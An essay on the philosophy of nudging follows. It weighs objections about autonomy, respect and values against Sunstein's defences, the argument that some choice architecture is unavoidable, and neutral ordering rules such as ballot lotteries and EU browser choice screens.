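The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books in 2014. He noticed that the book describes two groups of people. Ordinary people have impulses, laziness and rules of thumb, while "we", the law professors and behavioural economists, understand their choices better than they do and can arrange those choices. This reminds Waldron of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a colonial elite gives the natives simple moral rules because it does not trust them to work out the exceptions.

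Waldron starts from the premise that people's self-respect includes a sense of their own worth as choosers. Automatic enrolment leaves an employee's habit of putting things off unchanged and uses it to give her a pension. Somebody else has then made her choosing "a mere means" to her own ends. The complaint holds even if the pension is good for her. It has much less force against the text that reminds a heart patient to take his medicine, because the doctor is helping him act on his own judgement.

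Waldron thinks the problem is easiest to see in the selective use of statistics, although he does not accuse Sunstein of this. By his figures, lung cancer will kill 15 to 20 percent of sixty-year-old men who have smoked a pack a day for forty years. He suggests that regulators prefer to say that smoking raises the risk because smokers might take comfort in the 80 to 85 percent who will not die of it. Americans also report about 112 million episodes of drunk driving a year, and crashes involving alcohol killed 10,228 people in 2010, or about one for every 11,000 episodes. Lawmakers instead say that alcohol is responsible for 31 percent of traffic deaths. Waldron says that figure is almost useless for judging how dangerous it is to drive drunk. But drivers also need the death rate for sober trips to make much use of the one-in-11,000 figure, so an official who took their reasoning seriously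 would give them both rates.

Waldron concedes that automatic enrolment hardly sounds insulting when people are free to opt out. He is more troubled by what he calls "nudge-world", where well-meaning officials and self-interested marketers between them steer almost everything a person does.

### Bypassing deliberation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to how nudges influence people. Their 2010 essay, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), defines autonomy as the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. Hausman and Welch hold that a government should treat its citizens as agents who direct their own lives, and should therefore be reluctant to influence them except by rational persuasion. A default pushes people towards one choice without giving them a reason for it, so it can reduce their autonomy while leaving their options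 almost unchanged.

Hausman and Welch compare two employers. One sets up a pension plan that employees can join, which gives them a new option. The other designs the plan around her employees' known weaknesses so that they will contribute more. They think only the second employer acts paternalistically. They then imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. If such messages worked, Hausman and Welch would find them more threatening than a fine for not wearing a seat belt, because the reluctant driver at least knows what the law demands and decides to obey it.

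They do not object to cooling-off periods, which let buyers reconsider a purchase, or to mandated (or active) choice. Both counteract hasty or careless decisions without favouring an option. A reminder is similar if it only brings back a forgotten fact. The complaint about deliberation therefore differs from Waldron's. A compulsory cooling-off period gives buyers more time to think, but it may still seem condescending to one who had already thought the purchase over. A toothpaste company that used subliminal messages purely for profit would bypass its customers' deliberation without claiming to know what was good for them.

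The objection faces an obvious difficulty, because persuasion is never purely rational. A doctor's smile or air of authority may sway a patient more than her arguments do. Hausman and Welch accept this, but answer that "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains" between offering someone reasons and exploiting their inattention. That reply is plausible, but it shifts the objection's focus from what happens in the patient's head to what the doctor is trying to do.

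Nudges also may not always bypass reasoning. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, the claim that they do rests on the idea that genuine reasons can reach only slow, conscious reflection, whereas nudges work on fast, automatic processes. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a person under the influence of a nudge can still reason well. An employee might, for instance, take a pension default as a sign that her employer thinks the plan suits most people, and sensibly give that some weight. Parmer sees a different danger, that designers can rely on people's own reasoning to lead them to the designers' ends. The employee's inference could mislead her if her employer had chosen the default for its own benefit.

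### Unchecked power and other people's values

In 2012 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued that merely authorizing a government to nudge increases its arbitrary power and so reduces its citizens' liberty. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) explains the theory behind this argument, which is Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. On this account, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power, even if nobody ever uses it. They remain free if they control the interference. For example, a man who wants to eat less sugar might give his partner the key to his candy cabinet and agree with her that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The locked cabinet interferes with his snacking, but his partner is not imposing her will on him.

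This applies to nudges only if citizens cannot control them, perhaps because the nudges are hard to detect. Citizens would lack control if a ministry could reorder the options on a benefits website whenever it liked without telling anyone, but a patient would have control over a text reminder that they had requested and could cancel.

Schmidt agrees that freedom of choice is not a sufficient answer, but thinks transparency and democratic control are. He points out that control need not be constant. A rider whose horse is already going the right way can leave the reins alone and still be in control, because she would pull them if it turned. He also argues that public nudges can increase people's freedom by limiting companies' nudges, which are less accountable. By contrast, the philosopher Mark White thinks people are already on their guard against sellers' tricks but do not expect them from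 officials, according to the Independent Institute's review of his book *The Manipulation of Choice*.

Shoppers can protect themselves somewhat by being on their guard, but they usually have no control over how a supermarket arranges its shelves. Schmidt's argument is the stronger of the two on this point, but it is less satisfying for a contractarian because democratic control gives Jane only one vote among millions, and she may be outvoted.

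In Policy Options, White argues that officials cannot know all of each person's interests, so they pick a simple goal such as health or wealth and treat it as everyone's. His main complaint is therefore about values, and it would apply even to officials under perfect democratic control. A new employee may need her money for a deposit on a home or an elderly relative's medical bills, but automatic enrolment works on her inertia in the same way as on the inertia of a colleague who has no better use for the money.

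Sunstein's defence, that such nudges concern only the means to people's ends, is harder to sustain when people have different ends. Mills (2017), in *The Choice Architect's Trilemma*, imagines two co-workers, Alice and Brian. Alice values saving for its own sake, while Brian saves only in case he loses his job. A policy that makes both save more affects Brian's means but Alice's ends, and the state usually can't tell which citizens resemble Alice.

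White's complaint does not apply to every nudge. In *The richness of personal interests*, White (2013) says that his primary objection does not hold when the goal is to benefit other people, as with recycling, although he still worries about manipulation. A text reminding a patient of an appointment she made herself also does not impose anyone else's values on her. But White does object to compulsory food labels, which usually emphasize measures such as fat content. The label's designer has decided what matters even for people whose diets encourage fat and restrict carbohydrates.

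### Does an exit option restore respect?

Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, replies to Waldron that nudges preserve people's capacity for agency because they preserve freedom of choice. He adds that many nudges, such as calorie labels and warnings, educate people, which strengthens that capacity. He argues that even a default can serve agency, because people have limited time and attention, particularly if they are poor, and may prefer to spend them on something else. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, warns that abstraction "can be a trap". He asks critics to say which nudges they mean, because an objection to defaults may have no force against reminders.

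This is good advice, and most of the complaints above do not apply to the heart patient's text. But looking at particular cases only narrows the objections. They can still be raised against automatic enrolment and the fruit display, which Sunstein's educative examples do not help to defend. A case-by-case defence also cannot settle Waldron's worry about nudge-world, which is about how nudges accumulate. A life full of them could be oppressive even if each were harmless alone, as one advertisement is.

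The freedom to opt out of a nudge is a weak answer to the objection that the nudge is condescending. Suppose a waiter hands an adult customer the children's menu and tells her that the full one is available at the bar. She can still order anything, and fetching the other menu takes only a few seconds. But she is offended by his opinion of her, and being able to get the full menu doesn't change that opinion. The option still matters, because refusing to serve her anything else would be worse.

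An exit is a better answer to the complaint about values, but mainly for people who notice it. The employee saving for a deposit can leave the pension plan if she knows that she is in it and what it costs her. Mills argues that if a nudge works because people do not reflect, they are unlikely to use the exit, and if it prompts them to reflect so that they can use it, it starts to look like ordinary information or persuasion. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, supports nudging but rejects the argument that nudges pose no threat to liberty because they barely affect incentives. His defence depends on whether the architect has a legitimate aim.

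Most people do not seem to take offence. Sunstein reports a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States. When asked about a company that put healthy food at eye level and sweets behind the counter to improve its employees' health, 82.6 percent of Swedes and 76.4 percent of Americans found this acceptable. These figures count against the claim that nudges insult everybody. They do not show that the remaining quarter of Americans are oversensitive, and Sunstein says that people may accept or reject policies that they would judge differently on reflection.

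### Why Sugden does not defend the rational self

Sugden does not share Hausman and Welch's view that psychological influence threatens autonomy. Some writers treat the inner rational agent as a person's authentic self and the rest of their psychology as an obstacle to it. In his reply to the critics of *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden asks why he should think he lacks autonomy just because ordinary human psychology governs his choices, and what else could govern them. On this view, a craving set off by the smell of buns is as much his own as a conclusion he reaches by reasoning.

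He also regards the demand for rationality as a kind of elitism. If people's preferences and beliefs deserve respect only when they are those of a rational agent, an expert can dismiss the rest as errors. Critics who make the complaint about deliberation come close to the view he opposes when they treat a person's reasoning as the real self.

Sugden therefore compares the paternalist to a parent for a different reason than other critics do. When Waldron says that nudging takes advantage of his deficiencies "in the way one indulges a child", he means that it leaves his reasoning undeveloped. White adds that most parents let children make mistakes so that they will learn. Sugden is concerned with the adult's standing. Parents may decide for a small child without the child's agreement, but one adult may not do so for another, however childishly the other chooses. Even if Jane eats cake for a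 silly reason, or for none, the canteen director must still treat her as someone whose agreement counts.

This makes Sugden's objection stronger, because Jane does not have to prove that she is rational. Awkwardly, though, because he equates autonomy with feeling in control, he could not say that subliminal messages had made a viewer less autonomous if the viewer felt in control while brushing his teeth. He could object only that nobody had asked the viewer to agree to the messages.

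### Telling people about the default

Waldron thinks nudging may be less of an affront if people can find out what the nudger is doing. Sunstein cites two experiments that suggest defaults still work when people know about them.

George Loewenstein and colleagues studied advance directives, the documents in which people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with some choices already filled in. The researchers told some of them about the defaults beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced what people chose. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues let participants contribute money to climate protection, with an amount already entered. They told some participants that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both. None of these disclosures significantly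 reduced the default's effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also finds that disclosure makes no difference.

However, disclosure may greatly weaken a default even when an experiment finds no statistically significant change. Suppose an experiment had the same enrolment rates under its two defaults as Goldin and Reck's company, and put 100 people in each of four groups: either default, with or without disclosure. Even if the default's effect appeared to be the same with and without disclosure, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points. The experiment could not rule out that disclosure had removed almost half of the default's 36.8-point effect.

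It also matters why a disclosed default still works. Sunstein suggests that disclosure may strengthen the signal that the default is a good choice. A customer who learns that the fruit is in front for health reasons gains a reason to take it, which should largely satisfy Hausman and Welch. But people may also follow a default out of inertia, which may persist even when they know about it. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by telling some participants that an expert chose the default and others that it was chosen by coin toss. If people treat defaults as advice, most of the effect should disappear in the second group.

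Disclosing a nudge may not make it less condescending. A sign saying "We put the fruit first because you tend to choose badly" would be transparent but ruder than no sign. Sunstein accepts that drawing attention to a display may provoke some customers into resisting it.

### Teaching people to choose

Waldron ends by wishing that somebody would make him a better chooser. A boost aims to do this by building a person's own skill at deciding instead of steering a particular choice. Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig compared nudges and boosts in *Nudge versus Boost* (2016). One way to tell them apart in practice is to withdraw the intervention. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and probably a boost if the improvement lasts.

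A standard example is teaching people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a false alarm to 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, 99 also test positive. Only 9 of the 108 people with positive results are ill, or one in twelve, though many would think a positive result means they are probably ill. The teacher can explain this method without knowing whether a person should take the test. Someone who learns it can use it on the next test, and can ask for the missing baseline when an official says only that smoking raises the risk of cancer.

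Boosts are therefore most attractive where people's goals differ, or where officials do not know those goals or cannot be trusted to serve them. Herzog and Hertwig's 2025 review, *Boosting*, presents boosts partly as a response to the complaint that nudging depends on benevolent choice architects. But a boost works only if people can learn the skill it teaches and have the time and motivation to learn and use it.

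Those conditions often fail for pensions. Waldron quotes Thaler and Sunstein's observation that employees leave retirement seminars excited about saving more, then fail to follow through. Edna already thinks her pension plan is a terrific idea, so another lesson about its advantages would not help her much. People also can't study every decision they face. In his reply to Waldron, *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* (In Due Course), Joseph Heath calls Waldron's outlook "Enlightenment 1.0" and says he wrote his book *Enlightenment 2.0* to explain why people should stop thinking that way.

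There is no good single figure for how well boosts work. The 2025 synthesis by Kaiser and colleagues included skills training, but its small corrected average also covers nudges and incentives. Success is also hard to define. If a seminar leaves employees better informed but they still save the same amount, an official who wanted them to save more will call it a failure, while someone who wanted them to decide for themselves may not.

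Boosts also require judgements about good choices, because somebody has to decide which skills are worth teaching. A class on reading food labels that covers only fat has the same fault White finds in the labels. Lessons can also steer people while appearing to inform them, as the motivational rhetoric in Bernheim's lessons on compound interest did.

Whether people can decline a lesson matters a great deal to a contractarian. An economist can recommend an optional class to an employee who wants to understand her pension. But a compulsory class may take a whole afternoon from a colleague who already understands hers, while opting out of a default would have taken her only ten minutes of paperwork.

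## If some choice architecture is unavoidable, is steering justified?

An employer can decide against offering a class on pensions, but she still needs a rule for new employees who never return the pension form. Either they are in the plan or they are not, and her rule will affect how many of them save. Thaler and Sunstein think that facts like this make many objections to nudging "a literal nonstarter". Grill calls the inevitability argument arguably the most important one they have. Written out in full, it has six steps:

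1. Someone has to present the options in some way.
2. Every way of presenting them influences what people choose. (The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell answers that people can overcome such influences by reflecting.)
3. Influencing people by design is no worse than influencing them by accident. (Hausman, Welch and Grüne-Yanoff deny this.)
4. So whoever presents the options may choose the presentation for its effects.
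5. The effects to aim at are those that make the choosers better off. (Kelly and the contractarians say that this needs a separate argument.)
6. So whoever presents the options may choose the presentation that makes the choosers best off.

### What exactly is inevitable?

Thaler and Sunstein have changed their claim about what is unavoidable over the years. In 2003 they wrote that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", and in *Nudge* that "some kind of nudge is inevitable". In *Behavioral economics and paternalism*, revised from his 2012 Yale lectures, Sunstein wrote that choice architecture "(and hence a form of paternalism) is inevitable". Yet in the paper's abstract he also discusses objections that apply "where paternalism is optional". Ivanković and Moles distinguish four claims, about influence from the setting, deliberate design, nudging and paternalism.

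The setting inevitably influences choices, as the critics accept. A canteen has to put its food somewhere, and customers notice some places before others. But deliberate design, in which someone arranges the options with their effects on behaviour in mind, is often avoidable. A busy canteen worker may put each tray wherever there is room. Grill imagines a city that plans a park by looks and cost alone. A Zen garden might encourage meditation and a large open space might encourage games, but the city would not count either effect for or against a plan.

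Paternalism is avoidable too, as the suggestions of Carolyn's friends show. If she features the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximizes profit, she influences what the children eat without trying to benefit them. Whether nudging is avoidable depends on the definition. Ivanković and Moles follow a definition that requires a nudge to be easy to avoid and to aim at making choosers better off by their own judgment. Displays arranged for bribes or profit fail the second condition, and moving the desserts far enough away would fail the first. Kelly accepts that nudges are inevitable, because he applies the word to any presentation that has a predictable effect and leaves the options open. Even without the desserts, the soup and the salad would have to be in some order. But in this broad sense, the claim that nudges are inevitable adds little to the truism that some influence is inevitable,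 and it gives paternalism no more support.

Thaler and Sunstein might mean only that paternalism is the only option left to a planner who rules out bribes and other corrupt motives. Kelly replies that a planner can mean well without being a paternalist. In Kelly's example, a legislator is wording a referendum on property tax. She can propose to "raise taxes by 2 percent over last year" or to "maintain the same rate of increase". Voters tend to favour whatever sounds like the status quo, so the second wording will win more votes. Suppose she believes that lower taxes would be better for the voters, but that higher taxes would help the poorest citizens, who mostly don't vote. A paternalist would use the first wording, and a follower of Rawls would use the second.

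Some of Thaler and Sunstein's favourite examples of nudges are not paternalistic. The image of a fly in the urinals at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam improves men's aim, but Kelly points out that this mainly benefits the cleaners. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, accepts that an opponent of paternalism can like some nudges, such as warnings about allergens.

### Accident and design

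If a fallen tree sends a hiker down the left-hand path, nobody has imposed anything on her. Hausman and Welch think it matters whether someone intended the influence, even when an accident would influence people just as strongly. They write, as quoted by Collins, that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Grüne-Yanoff similarly argues that a government can avoid a morally suspect relationship with its citizens by declining to nudge them, however much their surroundings influence them.

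Grill grants that intentional nudging is avoidable but denies that the intention makes it wrong. Someone who puts up a warning sign at a power station intends to change people's behaviour, and may pick the design most likely to make them careful. In Grill's view, no man-made setting is morally neutral, so leaving one alone needs justification as much as changing it. Either choice may bring risks or upset legitimate expectations.

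The warning sign is an easy case because it gives people a reason to keep away, and Hausman and Welch don't object to giving reasons. Grill's other example, a park designer who chooses yellow bins to reduce littering, is closer to a disputed nudge, though few people would mind it. But Grill requires the designer to have the right to shape the place and to pursue an aim that is her legitimate concern. Litter is plainly a legitimate concern for a park designer, but it is much less clear that Jane's life expectancy is a legitimate concern for her canteen director.

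### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles defend a narrower version of the inevitability argument. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict the effects of every layout open to her, including the current one. A customer who has read about layouts that promote healthy eating recognizes one in her cafeteria and accuses her of manipulating him. She answers that she had to pick a layout and has a fairly good idea of how any of them would steer her customers.

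Her defence depends on the difference between controlling where the food goes and controlling what customers do as a result. Anyone who runs a cafeteria has the first kind of control, but the second also requires knowing what effect each position has. Carolyn knows these effects, so she decides the outcome even if she leaves everything where it is.

Naïve Bill has spent a week in "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of only one layout. If he arranges the food in any other way, he still chooses the layout but doesn't control how it affects his customers. Ivanković and Moles think the disgruntled customer has a legitimate complaint if Bill uses the layout whose effects he knows, because he could easily have avoided it.

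The customer then organizes a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The few remaining staff, who know nothing about behavioural science, accidentally put up almost the same layout. The cafeteria hires James, who is as expert as Carolyn. He sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles conclude that the customer has just as much to complain about under James as under Carolyn. The comparison is a good one because the two managers have the same knowledge and almost the same display, and differ only in that Carolyn acted and James did nothing. In a new building, or under a new regulation that requires a default, the architect can't even leave things alone.

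Carolyn needs to know fairly little. She must know which option a change will help most and which it will hurt most among her customers as a group, and she may sometimes be wrong. Casino designers know that most gamblers will leave with less money than they brought, but not whether a particular woman will pull the lever. Sometimes a layperson knows enough. For example, Ivanković and Moles imagine a prison warden who has only red and green paint and good evidence that one colour provokes the inmates and the other calms them.

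Even so, they claim that the argument holds only in some cases, most likely cafeterias and defaults. Research on nudging suggests that such cases may be rarer than they hope. The synthesis that Stehlík summarizes found no reliable way to predict which nudges succeed, so many real choice architects may be closer to Bill than to Carolyn.

Expertise is also an odd excuse. Bill and Carolyn could install the same display, yet only Bill would have wronged the customer. Ivanković and Moles reply that Carolyn is still responsible for how she arranged the food, though not for having arranged it. Keeping experts out of such jobs or ordering the food at random could restore the excuse that nobody chose the effects. Ivanković and Moles concede that this is sometimes possible, but expect it to become harder as behavioural research spreads. They would rather have someone like Carolyn in charge than someone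 like Bill.

Another worry is that a designed layout may influence people more strongly than an accidental one. Ivanković and Moles answer that it may equally influence them less. If a previous manager thoughtlessly put the desserts where customers on a diet can hardly resist them, a better layout would make the desserts easier to resist.

None of this shows that the aim should be the choosers' welfare. Ivanković and Moles defend only the permission to choose a layout for its effects. Suppose an expert has designed one school cafeteria's layout to draw attention to healthy foods that students overlook, while nobody with Carolyn's knowledge has touched the layout of another. On their view, the untouched layout is no better for being untouched. Whether the expert's layout is better depends on whether healthier eating is the right aim, which they leave open. Carolyn could use the same argument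 to defend a layout that promotes vegan dishes for the sake of animals.

### Intending an effect and foreseeing it

A critic might say that Carolyn intends her customers to eat more fruit, while James merely foresees that they will. Many philosophers think it worse to intend a harm than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Ivanković and Moles think this difference matters less when the side effect is reasonably certain. In their example, a manager could give the best spot to iron-enriched food, which would benefit most customers but could seriously harm anyone with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. She would be accountable for that harm even though she did not intend it, and they argue that she would be just as accountable if she had inherited the display and left it alone.

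Ivanković and Moles also cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often called a harm intentional even when the person who caused it had merely foreseen it. But as they acknowledge, people usually did not say the same about benefits, and most nudges are supposed to produce benefits. The way people use the word "intentional" also doesn't settle what a manager may do.

The case of the iron shows that James is responsible for what he foresees, but intentions can still matter to the customers. Suppose they get used to the fruit at the front and go back to eating cake. A manager who put the fruit there only because it spoils fastest has no reason to care what they eat, as long as the fruit doesn't rot, but a manager who wanted to change their diet will try something else. Customers who object to her control therefore have a reason to ask about her intention, because it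 affects what she will do next.

### Thinking one's way out

Mitchell objects that settings have this power over people only when they choose unreflectively. He cites evidence that simply asking people to give reasons for their choices can reduce the effect of describing an outcome as a gain rather than a loss.

Ivanković and Moles accept the evidence but doubt that reflection can do enough. They imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how layouts influence food choices and has her staff prompt students to think about their reasons. Jeff, a high school senior, reads the posters and follows the advice for a while. Then he gets busy with exams and his social life and stops noticing the prompts, and the layout affects his lunch again. If every shop and website prompted him to reflect, he could not respond to all of them, because his attention is limited.

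This is convincing about Jeff's lunch, which he eats every day, but less so about Thomas's operation, which he has to decide on only once. His doctor has to describe the risks somehow, but she can describe them both ways and ask for his reasons before he signs. If she could easily have reduced her influence on his choice, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse her for not doing so.

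### Whose purposes should guide the layout?

A contractarian can accept most of Ivanković and Moles's argument. Sugden does not think psychological influence threatens autonomy, so he has less need than Hausman and Welch to distinguish morally between accidental and deliberate influence. He can agree that someone has to choose a layout and that James is no more innocent than Carolyn.

But the argument does rule out doing nothing as a way of refusing to steer, at least for people who have to present the options. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Sugden imagines sitting in a roadside restaurant while a very obese stranger orders a huge all-day breakfast as an afternoon snack. He would do nothing, because another diner's food is not his business. The restaurant's owner can't stay out of it in the same way, because she has to write a menu.

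Still, having to make a decision does not entitle a person to make it for whatever purpose she likes. The chair of a meeting must take the motions in some order, and the order may affect the votes, but she may not pick the order that gets her own motion passed. The members can demand an order that she could justify to all of them. Likewise, an economist can tell Jane that the food has to go somewhere, but he must still give her a reason for putting it where it will change what she eats for lunch.

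That reason cannot simply be that she would otherwise make a mistake. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman also rejects purified preferences as the standard for calling a choice flawed.

Ivanković and Moles allow that a choice architect may need public reasons, meaning reasons that the people affected could understand or accept. A contractarian would insist on reasons that every affected person could accept. Some layouts meet this test easily. For example, if the canteen puts the most popular dishes at separate counters to shorten the queue, the director can tell Jane that she will get her cake sooner.

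To guard against bad architects, Thaler and Sunstein want rules that reduce fraud and limit the power of interest groups, and they call transparency a primary goal. Transparency would partly answer the critics who, as Schmidt reports, think nudges are harder to control than taxes and mandates because nudges are less conspicuous. But accountability helps Jane only if the director answers to her. A director who answers to a health-conscious employer may be fully accountable and still keep the cake at the back. If the director publishes her reasons, Jane can see what the display is for, but she may still reject its purpose.

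Competition gives Jane more, because she can act on her disagreement. Sugden argues that entrepreneurs in competitive markets give people every opportunity for feasible voluntary exchange that they collectively want to use. If a street has several cafés, one can put the fruit in front and another the cake, and nobody has to decide which is better for Jane. Law & Liberty's *The Paternal State and the Police State* accuses Thaler and Sunstein of ignoring both competition between firms and the difference between state and private action. The complaint about competition is too strong, since their 2003 article says that a cafeteria with terrible food will lose customers. But the difference between state and private action does matter here, because Jane can leave a café whose layout she dislikes, while a government rule about layouts would apply in the next café too.

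The obvious reply is that firms also steer people, for profit. Ivanković and Moles warn that giving up on well-meant design will sometimes leave people to businesses that exploit their weaknesses. Grill gives an example from his time as a graduate student in Stockholm, when he often bought sweets and drinks from vending machines in a subway station. While he waited for a train, he had little to do except look at them. He was sometimes glad of the machines but mostly wished they were not there, and he regretted these purchases more than similar ones from staffed kiosks. Competition from another machine on the same platform would not have helped him.

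Sugden could answer that the machine's owner does not claim to know what is good for Grill, and merely offers him a trade he can refuse. This explains why the owner is not a paternalist, but it does not make the sweets easier to resist. Competition mostly improves the things customers compare when choosing where to eat, such as price and taste. They seldom compare layouts, so a café may lose little business by using its layout to steer them towards its most profitable dishes.

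Competition over layouts therefore works best for people who already know which layout they want, such as a dieter looking for a café that keeps its cakes out of sight. It does little for a commuter on a platform or an employee with only one canteen in the building. An employer could give her staff some of the same choice by running two counters, one with fruit at the front and the other with cake, but she would still have to decide which counter to put nearer the door.

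## Can options be presented without favouring any of them?

The employer who has to put one of her two counters nearer the door could toss a coin. This would be a preference-neutral ordering rule, one that arranges options without regard to which the architect wants chosen. Somebody still has to order the options, which is the premise of the inevitability argument, but such a rule lets her do so without aiming at the order's effects.

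Suppose 1,000 people choose among five options, 800 on merit and 200 by taking whatever comes first. A fixed order gives the first option 200 extra choices. If a computer shuffles the list separately for each person, every option gets 40 extra choices on average. The table adds an invented split of the 800 merit-based choices.

| Option | Chosen on merit | Total if E always comes first | Average total with a shuffle for each person |
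|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 240 | 280 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| C | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| D | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| E | 80 | 280 | 120 |

If E is always at the top, it wins despite having the least support on merit. Shuffling the order puts A back in the lead, but the overall shares still differ from those among the 800. A falls from 30 percent to 28 percent, and E rises from 10 percent to 12 percent. Shuffling is fair between the options, but the other 200 people still take whatever is at the top.

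### Lotteries and rotation on the ballot

Until 1975, California put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. That year its supreme court struck down both this rule and alphabetical ballots. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe the random draw that replaced them. Officials seal the 26 letters in identical capsules, shake them in a container and draw them one by one to make a new alphabet, which sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the name at the top moves to the bottom, so in a five-candidate race each candidate comes first in 16 districts.

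In the example, rotation would give each option almost exactly 40 extra choices, provided the 200 were spread evenly across the districts. With separate shuffles, chance would play a slightly larger part, and an option would usually get between 29 and 51. A single draw without rotation would give all 200 to whichever option won the draw. Each option would still average 40 over many draws, but that is little help to a candidate who runs once. California nevertheless uses a single draw for local elections and does not rotate the names (Miller 2010, *Election by Lottery*).

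How much ballot order matters depends on what else voters know. Ho and Imai studied 473 candidates in statewide elections between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, where the ballot shows each candidate's party, they found no detectable effect on major-party candidates. In primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, being listed first generally raised a major-party candidate's vote share by one to three percentage points. In nonpartisan races, the gain was two or three points. They estimate that ballot order might have changed the winner in up to 12 percent of the primaries. An earlier study had estimated that being listed first gave George W. Bush 9.5 points in California in 2000. Ho and Imai attribute such large estimates partly to testing many candidates one at a time, which is bound to produce some striking results by chance.

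A single draw for ballot order can affect who wins an election. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analysed 29,076 nonpartisan local elections from 1995 to 2021. Being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. Among candidates who did not already hold the office, it added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. So even when a lottery gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, some benefit more than others from getting that place.

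Changing the order can also mislead voters. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) studied judicial elections in North Carolina, where some contests show the candidates' parties and others do not. Partisan voters may use the order of the parties in the labelled contests to guess the candidates' parties in the others, and may vote for the wrong candidate if the orders differ. Shuffling also does not remove every effect of layout. When voters rank candidates, some fill in a pattern, such as straight down the column, and *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* finds that this may affect results even when the order is fully random.

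A lottery for ballot order is hard to rig if it is held late enough. California draws its letters after all but the write-in candidates have been certified, so a party can't pick a nominee whose name will come first. Miller reports that some other states list incumbents first or let local officials decide the order, which makes manipulation more tempting.

### Alphabetical order and sorting

Alphabetical order doesn't depend on what the architect wants either, and it takes the chooser the least effort when she already knows the name she is looking for. But it favours the same names every time, and a new firm can exploit it by choosing a name that starts with "Aa". Apple must offer iPhone users in the European Union a list of web browsers. According to its *About the browser choice screen in the EU*, the web page for developers lists the browsers alphabetically, while each user's phone shows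 them in random order. If phones also used alphabetical order, a little-known browser called Aloha would come first in most of the countries.

A list can also let the chooser decide how to order the options. Mary can sort health plans by premium, which puts Bronze first, or by cover, which puts Gold first. The first plan is then the best one by the criterion she chose, so taking it may be quite sensible. The insurer still chooses which criteria to offer and how the list looks before she picks one. If the list opens with "recommended" plans at the top, that order is a default, and many people will never change it.

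Sorting is harder for Mary than a shuffle because she has to know what matters to her. Insurers can also exploit it. When plans are sorted by price, an insurer can move up the list by cutting its premium and making patients pay more of each bill. Sorting by likely total cost would be harder to exploit, but somebody would have to estimate how ill Mary is going to be.

### Making people choose

Active choice removes the default, but some rule must still set the order in which the options are listed. The European Union has tried active choice on a large scale with choice screens, which ask people to pick a web browser or search engine instead of using the one that came with the device. Microsoft had to show one to Windows users from 2010, and Google had to show one on Android phones from 2020. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant technology companies, has required them more widely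 since March 2024.

A random list is neutral only among the options on it. Apple's list contains Safari and up to 11 other browsers, which Apple selects mainly by their downloads in that country the year before, so a new browser needs users before it can appear. Apple also admits only one browser per developer, which prevents developers from gaining extra places. Without such a limit, the seller of one of the five options in the example could list it under three names, hold three of the seven places and get about 86 of the 200 careless choices instead of 40.

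Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Can browser choice screens be effective?*, tested such details on 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland, who set up a simulated phone or computer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, commissioned the experiment. When Chrome was listed fourth instead of first, its share of choices fell by seven percentage points, a relative drop of 11 percent. The same change lowered the share of the preinstalled browser, Samsung Internet or Edge, by six points, a relative drop of 38 percent. Position therefore had a larger proportional effect on the less popular product.

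Timing also affected the choice: 11 percent of people chose the preinstalled browser when the screen appeared during setup, compared with 19 percent when it appeared only after they had clicked on that browser. A company can therefore obey a rule about random order and still help its own product by choosing when to show the screen. The screens didn't significantly lengthen the setup, and 98 percent of participants said they wanted one. On a real phone, though, people may be in more of a hurry than paid participants.

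Two studies of the Digital Markets Act seem to disagree about whether choice screens changed much. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, estimates that the law reduced Google's share of searches by less than 1 percent and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5 percent. He puts the effect of the earlier Microsoft screen on Internet Explorer at 2 percent at most. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox had 113 percent more users on Apple devices, and 12 percent more on Android, than it would otherwise have had.

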